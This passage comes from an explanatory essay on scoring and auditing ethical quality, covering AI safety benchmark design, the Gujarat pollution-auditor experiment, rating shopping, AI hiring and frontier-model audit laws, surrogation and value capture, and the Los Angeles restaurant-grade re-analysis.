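Their easiest recommendation to adopt is for every benchmark to list what it leaves out. This may keep a buyer from reading a good jailbreak score as evidence of honesty, though it doesn't stop gaming. They also recommend more open-ended testing, such as automated searches for new attacks, and ways for outsiders to report failures. An open-ended search is harder to train for because the developer can't know in advance what it will test. Its results also vary between runs, so it is less suitable for ranking models with similar scores.

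Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of everything that affects a result, including the model, the instructions and any AI judge. They also want test-makers to keep revising benchmarks with help from affected communities. These recommendations conflict because results from a revised benchmark can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A test-maker can satisfy both by numbering each revision and running the old and new versions side by side for a while.

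Another recommendation is to weight each kind of request by how often people make it. The review's formula multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a large collection of real chats. The table applies this formula to the review's figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Not refused, per million requests |
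|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

(The review prints about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which do not follow from its formula.)

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 points, but the model lets through about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as for self-harm. An average of the four refusal rates would hide this difference. If the score were weighted only by frequency, a developer could almost ignore self-harm without losing points, even though a single bad answer could contribute to a death. The designer therefore has to weight each failure by its severity as well. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 included a principled reason for those levels.

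## Auditors and their incentives

Good questions and sensible weights don't help much if the scorer gains from a favourable result. Many auditors' income depends on the organisations they assess. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when that changes. They studied factory pollution, which an auditor can measure far more precisely than honesty or safety, so imprecise measurement is unlikely to explain the false reports they found.

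### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

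The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and the regulator rarely checked auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

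Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' readings by sending engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at some of the plants without warning. They call these repeat measurements backchecks. The table compares the auditors' readings for airborne particles with the backchecks at plants under the usual system.

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
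| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required. The backchecks also included more very low readings than the auditors' reports did. An auditor who invents a figure just under the limit makes some clean plants look dirtier than they are. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backchecks were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings.

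Duflo and colleagues designed a different system with the regulator and tested it in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and about half of them, chosen at random, got the new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
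- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the backchecks but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

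Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully. The share of their readings within the limit exceeded the share in backchecks by about 5 percentage points, down from 29. But some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that had hired them. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. When Duflo and colleagues also adjust this comparison for actual pollution, the estimate is less certain and no longer statistically significant.

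The plants under the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group make the estimate larger. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

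The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above it. This is probably because the regulator penalized large violations much more often. Plants received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases where they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where they exceeded it by less than 50%. A regulator that judged the reform only by how many readings met the limit would have missed the fall in pollution.

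### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues assigned plants to the new system at random, so they can attribute the differences to the reform as a whole. They can't say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the parts together. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The evidence on accuracy pay, which started only in the second year, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but not at the other plants. However, at the start of the second year auditors also received new assignments and saw how the formula would have scored their earlier work. Either could account for part of the jump.

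Tentative evidence suggests that backchecks also improve accuracy on their own. When the engineering colleges finally visited plants under the usual system, auditors who had recently had a backcheck became more accurate at those plants, although the results didn't affect their pay. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the reform's effects, because firms working under both systems had the extra money throughout but reported differently under each.

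One part might fail without the others. Suppose an honest report would cost a plant 100,000 rupees in penalties, and an auditor caught lying would lose 300,000 rupees in future income. If the plant can choose its auditor, it can look for one who is willing to lie. Random assignment prevents this, but the plant can still offer a bribe. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, lying costs the auditor an expected 60,000 rupees, so any bribe between 60,000 and 100,000 rupees would leave both the plant and the auditor better off.

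The regulator can rule out such a bribe by raising p above F/L, which is one third in this example. It can also raise L by paying auditors more, so that they have more to lose. Higher pay without backchecks would do little, because an auditor could keep the money and invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues point out that backchecks without random assignment would also be weak, because plants would still prefer auditors with a reputation for leniency.

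Accuracy pay made agreement with the backchecks a target. The formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the backchecks, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. An auditor whose water readings were half a standard deviation too low and whose air readings were half a standard deviation too high could get a perfect score. This would be hard to exploit without knowing the backcheck results. Colluding with the people doing the backchecks would be more practical, and Duflo and colleagues say this could weaken the effect in the longer run.

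They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. These figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution, and the experiment lasted only two years. But the effects on reporting are large and show that certification and a limit on years of service had not been enough to make auditors honest.

### Shopping for ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Under the issuer-pays model, a company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors use the rating to judge the risk that the company won't repay. If the company can get preliminary opinions from several agencies and publish only the best, investors will see ratings that are too high even if every agency is honest.

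Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each agency is right on average, but the highest of the three ratings is on average 0.85 points too high. A company that uses the highest rating benefits from the same selection effect as the lucky cashier in the supermarket example.

Shopping for ratings is more rewarding when agencies disagree. If their ratings have a correlation of ρ, the best of three exceeds the average rating by about 0.85 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations. For credit ratings, with the correlation of 0.99 mentioned earlier, the gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For ESG ratings, with an average correlation of 0.54, it is 0.57. Companies can advertise their best ESG rating even if they cannot choose who rates them.

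An agency may also raise its ratings on purpose to avoid losing a client. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake. A conflict of interest explains this better than a difference in methods does, though companies that offered the agency more business might also have differed in other ways.

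Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, examined how two teams at a single agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had staff who could assess these products more accurately than its published ratings suggested.

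In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay upfront for ratings. An agency that gives a harsh opinion now keeps its fee, but the company can still take its next bond elsewhere. Three former heads of the American financial regulator had earlier supported making companies change their financial auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Rotation might help by limiting how long an auditor can profit from one client, but clients could still choose lenient auditors, as plants in Gujarat could.

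The European Union's regulation on ESG ratings, Regulation 2024/3005, is due to apply from July 2026. Rating providers based in the EU will generally need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which will also supervise them. They will have to disclose information about their methods, so investors will be able to see more of how a rating was produced. They will also have to keep rating separate from businesses such as consulting, which stops them from giving a company a generous rating in the hope of selling it advice. But companies can still pay for their own ratings, and providers can choose their own methods, so a company can look for the provider whose method suits it best.

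### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions to hire an independent auditor every year to check it for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

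In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. An employer that doesn't use software covered by the law has nothing to publish, so the missing reports don't show that over 95% of employers were breaking the law. If only 5% of the 391 employers used such software, about nine in ten of those users had published an audit, but if half used it, fewer than one in ten had.

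Employers also have a lot of say in whether the law applies to them. It covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring, and an employer can decide that its software doesn't qualify because recruiters only glance at the scores. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or is breaking the law.

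According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, Wright and colleagues also point out that an audit showing bias could help rejected applicants sue, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to publish nothing. Suppose 100 employers have audits done and 40 of the audits show possible discrimination. If half of the employers with good results publish them and none of the others do, the public will see 30 audits, all with good results. The published results would be misleading even if every auditor had done honest work.

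The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The Comptroller's own summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or post an audit. Wright and colleagues had the same difficulty.

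RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations. STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives similar figures and adds that the city received only two complaints in two years. Both companies are vendors that may benefit from employers' worry about the law, so their accounts call for some caution. Even if the complaint count is accurate, it is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

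Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would help find employers that ignore the law. The city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software, and to publish an audit if it does. A missing statement would then be a clear violation, and the city could more easily punish employers for false ones.

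### Who chooses, pays and rechecks AI auditors

New laws on AI audits can be compared with the systems in Gujarat and New York by asking who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
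| New York City | The employer | The employer | The city, with limited proactive checks |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The AI developer | Presumably the developer | No routine repeat audit in published summaries |
| California, from 2029 | Left open by the law | Left open by the law | A state agency, which may investigate reports of misconduct |

Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers, SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A developer of the most advanced models must hire an auditor every year if its revenue exceeded $500 million the year before (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

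The law is stronger than New York City's in some ways. A revenue threshold gives developers less room to decide that they are exempt, and covered developers must register with the state, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. The auditor must also have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to state authorities, so it can't simply withhold a bad result.

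But the developer still chooses the auditor. The law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, which presumably includes owning its shares. The ban can't cover the auditor's fee, since the law requires the developer to hire an auditor. An audit firm that hopes for next year's contract has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer above the threshold.

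The audit also checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. A developer that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot, even if the second is safer. This could give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Some leading firms had already weakened their commitments before any such audits began. Readers of the audit report would also need to read the framework to know what a pass means.

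California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) became law on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system to meet a requirement of state law must register with a state agency. The law doesn't itself require developers to have audits, though other laws may. It also doesn't specify who should choose or pay the auditor, and it states that reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a forbidden interest.

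The independence rules also bar auditors from assessing their own earlier work, and bar a firm from assigning anyone who worked on the audited system for the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore apply once the report is finished.

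The auditor must also describe any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Otherwise, a developer could get a clean report by withholding the worst evidence. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The state can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. The law protects an auditor's employees who report violations, and they can notice a false audit report much more easily than job applicants in New York can notice hidden software. An investigation still depends on someone coming forward. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, but almost nobody checked their readings.

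Other proposals would give the government a larger role. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, though developers would still hire them. California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to MLex (2026). A licence gives auditors something to lose, which raises L in the bribery example, but raising L has little effect if p, the chance of getting caught, is close to zero.

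A developer could also invite outside evaluators to work inside the company. They would see more than an auditor who visits once a year, and might notice problems the company hadn't thought to document. But if the developer chose and paid them, and could end their access at any time, they would have even more to lose by criticising it. Their independence would be more credible if someone else appointed them and they could publish their findings without the developer's approval.

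A government could copy the Gujarat system more closely by charging developers a fee, paying auditors from that money, and assigning the auditors to developers at random. A second team could then repeat some of the auditors' work without warning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need time to learn about a client, as they probably would with AI developers. Random assignment would also require enough qualified auditors with no ties to the developers.

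Backchecks would work best for results that two teams can measure in the same way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 95% of harmful requests and a second team gets 70% with the same model, settings and questions, someone should find out why. A judgment about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is harder to recheck, because honest experts may disagree. If two auditors' pay depended on matching each other, each would have a reason to write what they expected the other to write, and an auditor who noticed a danger that most experts would miss could lose money by reporting it.

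## Whether ethical quality should be scored

Better questions and independent auditors can make an ethics score more accurate. But some critics think scoring does harm even when the score is accurate and nobody cheats, because it changes what people pay attention to and care about.

### Surrogation and value capture

Imagine that a regulator scores care homes on how well they respect residents' dignity, and that the score is the share of residents who have signed their own care plan. Three managers could all reach 100% without treating anyone better:

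- Anna knows that a signature proves little, but she wants her bonus. She has her staff collect signatures without explaining the plans.
- Ben has come to believe that respecting dignity means getting plans signed. When a woman complains that nobody talks to her father, Ben finds the father's signature in the file and is honestly puzzled.
- Clara became a carer because she enjoyed old people's company. She now cares most about her home's place in the monthly ranking, and an hour spent listening to a resident feels like an hour lost.

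All three are gaming the score, but only Anna knows it. Ben treats the measure as if it were the goal, a mistake accounting researchers call surrogation. Clara's case is value capture, in which a simplified version of a person's values replaces the original. The threat of a fine might stop Anna, but Ben and Clara don't think they are doing anything wrong.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term surrogation in *Lost in translation*. In two experiments, they found that managers tend to use measures as surrogates for their company's strategy, but do so less when their pay depends on several measures of a strategic goal instead of one. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive pay, and even when they changed it so that people who maximised the measure earned less than they could have. Someone who cared only about pay would have stopped maximising the measure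 at that point, so greed can't be the whole explanation.

The experiments concerned business strategy, so they don't show how much surrogation harms ethical conduct. But they suggest that a regulator who rewards dignity should use more than one measure of it. In a follow-up study, the same researchers found that managers were less prone to surrogation if they had helped to choose the strategy. Taking part in discussions about it did not seem to help as much.

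*Value Capture*, by the philosopher Nguyen (2024), gives three conditions for the effect on people like Clara. First, a person has rich or still unformed values. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, typically a number. Third, that version dominates their decisions without being adjusted to their own circumstances, or "takes over," as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

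Nguyen's main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, some schools served poor communities and others prepared students for the corporate world, so applicants had to think about what they wanted. The ranking depends mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Schools that kept to a different mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, and most gave that mission up. Nguyen treats this as a perverse incentive, because administrators could give in without changing their own values. But most applicants seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake, and he counts that as value capture.

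Someone who aims at a daily step count but checks after a few months whether she feels healthier is using a number without value capture, because she is still in charge of the measure. Nguyen also accepts that capture can be worth its drawbacks, because clear goals motivate people. But he describes a version that is hard to notice, in which people keep the old words for their values and define them in practice by a metric. An academic may still say that she cares about truth while judging each of her papers by its citations. Clara's care home could likewise keep "dignity" in its mission statement while judging dignity by a metric.

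### The case against scoring

The case against scoring ethical quality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ethical quality includes good judgement in situations that no list foresees.
2. A score covers only the indicators on its list.
3. Rewarding the score draws effort and attention towards the list.
4. So scoring lowers ethical quality.

O'Neill (2002) made much of this argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. She was talking mainly about British public services, which the government was controlling with more and more targets. Nurses aim to care for patients and teachers aim to teach, and in her view no set of targets can replace those aims. Officials choose indicators that are easy to measure and control, and even the people who devise them know they are substitutes. Yet the indicators change behaviour. If one exam board sets easier papers,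 schools have a reason to use it even if its syllabus is worse. Doctors who have to document everything have less time to listen to patients.

Strathern made a similar complaint about university audits. For example, a lecturer who has to state the aims of every class in advance might drop the open discussion in which her students learned the most. The complaint needn't be a case for abolishing audits. Introducing a 1999 BBC discussion in *Audit, Education, and Goodhart's Law*, McIntyre accepts that auditing is useful and necessary for some purposes but objects to the drive to audit everything.

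Much misconduct is foreseeable, even though most jobs also require judgement in situations that no one could list in advance. A simple rule to take the measurements would have covered the offence of the pollution auditors in Gujarat who invented readings. Unforeseen situations matter more for a hospice nurse who has to decide what to tell a frightened patient.

Some scoring methods, such as counting signed care plans, cover only what is on a list. But an experienced inspector who spends two days in a care home can mark it down for something nobody anticipated, and an automated audit can generate new situations to test an AI model. These methods cost more, and scorers often settle for the list, as Yu and colleagues found with AI safety benchmarks.

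The experiments on surrogation support the claim that rewards draw attention to the list, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why effort may follow. However, a reward can also increase total effort, not just redirect it. For instance, the poorly rated firms that Chatterji and Toffel studied later improved their environmental performance. Work on listed items can also improve things that aren't listed. An honest carer who needs a resident's signature, for example, has to explain the plan to him.

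Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Let w be the share of ethical quality that the list covers, a the improvement in that part, and b the decline in the rest. Ethical quality then changes by

wa − (1 − w)b

If the list covers 40% of what matters, and scoring raises that part by 10 points and lowers the rest by 5, overall quality rises by 4 − 3 = 1 point. If the list covers only 30%, quality falls by half a point. If the higher score comes entirely from gaming, the listed part has not improved, and any neglect of the rest lowers quality. The case against scoring is therefore strongest where most of what matters is off the list or the score is easy to game. Real numbers for this calculation would be hard to find, because things are usually left off the list when nobody knows how to measure them.

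Nguyen also objects that people flourish when they adjust their values in the light of their own experience, and a metric designed for a large institution discourages this. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to advance up the usual difficulty scale, then flourished once he aimed for elegant movement instead. This objection is persuasive about hobbies and careers but less so about duties to other people. A factory owner who adapts honest reporting to his own circumstances is doing what the regulator wants to prevent. People need room to decide how to meet a duty, such as how to show respect to a particular patient, more than they need room to decide whether to meet it.

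### Ethics benchmarks for AI

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further than O'Neill and argue that nobody can build a benchmark of whether an AI system is ethical.

One argument against scoring ethical quality is that moral dilemmas, which some researchers have proposed as test questions, have no right answers to score against. Philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, because five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Kant would refuse to push anyone, because that would use a person as a mere means.

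A test-maker might use public opinion instead. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as the young or the old. But if a car always makes the majority's choice, that shows only that its choices match the players' opinions, which may be wrong. Carmakers also have a commercial reason to prefer a different answer, because customers may not want a car that would sacrifice its passengers.

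LaCroix and Luccioni also make two arguments that apply to any ethics benchmark, including one that uses neither dilemmas nor opinion polls. Marking an answer as correct assumes that some moral fact makes it correct, and philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Even if they exist, a model in real use will eventually encounter situations unlike any in its training data, and some of its mistakes could be serious.

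Benchmarks can still be useful even though, as the argument about unfamiliar situations shows, none can certify a model as ethical. A driving test can't cover every road, but it keeps some dangerous drivers off them. If a model under test helps a user defraud his grandmother, the tester has learned something important, but a model that passes may only have been lucky with the questions.

The argument about moral facts is awkward for anyone who opposes scoring on ethical grounds. If there are no moral facts, it isn't a fact that scoring lowers ethical quality. An opponent could reply that she means quality by the standards of a particular group, such as nurses, but then a scorer could openly use the same standards. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend something close to this. They want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because researchers would then have to say which values they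 mean and whose. A score called "agreement with the nursing code" would be much less open to their objections than one called "ethics".

### Deciding whom to trust without scores

Without scores, people would rely on hearsay, status and private discretion. A family looking for a care home would ask friends, notice whether the carpets were clean and perhaps take the word of a doctor who had never been inside. These are also proxies that people can game. Relying on hearsay favoured the swindler with the investment club over the honest stranger with no references.

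Discretion also favours people with connections. Before the law school rankings, according to Nguyen, applicants read about schools' missions, talked to people and visited, and this made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. The rankings displaced some of that valuable reflection, but an applicant whose aunt was a judge presumably learned more from those conversations than one who had never met a lawyer. If a scorer publishes a bad score and the evidence behind it, people can at least compare the two, whereas a banker who turns someone down because of her accent can keep his reason to himself.

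O'Neill says that people have to place trust without guarantees and therefore need good evidence about where to place it, and she doubts that targets provide it. She notes that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as the targets did, and takes this as one sign that targets had failed. This is weak evidence, partly because, as she points out herself, people who tell pollsters that they don't trust hospital consultants still want their operations and complain about delays.

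### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Defenders of scoring have often relied on a study of restaurants. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades in January 1998, and most of its large cities soon required restaurants to display them. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen by about 5%, that restaurants' revenue had begun to depend on their hygiene scores, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. The last result matters most because admissions did not count toward the grades, so restaurants could not reduce them just by tidying up for an inspector.

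Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the reported fall in illness in 61% of the debates they identified about introducing it. The researchers had assumed the finding was right during three years of work on food safety, but it was not supported when they collected more data.

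Just before Los Angeles County began grading restaurants, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Between 1994 and 1999, reported salmonella cases fell from 25.2 to 11.8 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. In 1998 alone, the rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in Orange County.

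Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but they still estimated that "grading" had reduced admissions by about 24%, compared with 27% when they repeated the analysis for Los Angeles.

They also found a mistake in the method. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders as a second comparison, to allow for general changes in hospital admissions. The table shows how the logarithm of admissions changed after grading began.

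| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 |

Both kinds of admission changed by almost the same amount in the two places. The estimated effect of grading is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01, or practically nothing. But the original method assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. It therefore replaced both figures in the right-hand column with their average, −0.05, which gives (−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27. That looks like a fall of 24%. (The exact estimates are 0.02 and −0.28.)

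Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue. They stand by their finding of a decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agree that it isn't significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of it. It would also be odd for the grades to have a larger effect in Orange County than in Los Angeles, and the number of cases was already falling before the grades were introduced.

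The re-analysis doesn't prove that grades have no effect on health. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, so one outbreak can hide a real improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues say that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

They did not re-examine or dispute the findings on inspection scores and customers' choices, so there is still evidence that customers respond to a clear public grade. The rise in inspection scores is less informative, because the score was the target. Scores may have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that leniency increased over time, as well as evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

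Restaurant hygiene should also be easy to score, because most people agree about what a clean kitchen is, and illness provides an outside check, though a noisy one. Even so, some critics say the rules are unfair to cuisines that prepare food differently. An ethics score would face more disagreement and would usually have no outside check comparable to hospital data on illness.

### Giving scores a smaller role

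A regulator can use a score just to identify unacceptable conduct, without ranking everyone else. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested something similar. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another. Because the warnings are based on inspection scores, this last result doesn't show that fewer customers fell ill.

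A floor suits foreseeable misconduct, such as invented readings or locked fire exits. Everyone safely above it can stop thinking about the score, which should limit surrogation and value capture. But a floor doesn't show who is better than acceptable. A family choosing among fifty care homes that all pass learns nothing about which one is kindest, and a home gets no public credit for being kind.

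A low score can prompt an investigation without carrying a penalty. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 care homes neglect their residents, and that a crude score flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the other 950. Inspectors who visit all 135 flagged homes will find 40 cases of neglect, compared with about seven if they visited 135 homes at random. Since most of the flagged homes are innocent, the score would be a very poor public verdict, but it is very useful for deciding which homes to inspect.

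This gives up the speed and low cost that make scores attractive, because inspectors have to visit the homes. It also misses the ten neglectful homes that the score didn't flag, unless inspectors make some random visits. Managers who dread inspections will still have a reason to game the score. Outsiders could help catch such gaming if they had the underlying records. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho recommends releasing detailed inspection data so that others can examine how well a food safety programme works.

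A written judgement can cover things nobody thought to put on a list, such as how the staff of a care home dealt with an unexpected death. It is one way to provide the "more intelligent" accountability that O'Neill later called for, according to Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance*. But readers can't easily compare a thousand written reports, and two inspectors may describe the same home quite differently. Relying on inspectors' judgement also brings back some of the private discretion that scores were meant to limit, although inspectors who publish their reasons are easier to challenge than a banker who gives none.

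Publishing a number beside the text makes comparison easier, but people may then ignore the text. Nguyen gives the example of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its committee published a long report with the ranking and warned clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to move up the ranking, even though no concrete reward depended on it. An inspectorate that wants people to read its reports may therefore have to leave the number out, but families without time to read them will then go back to asking their friends.
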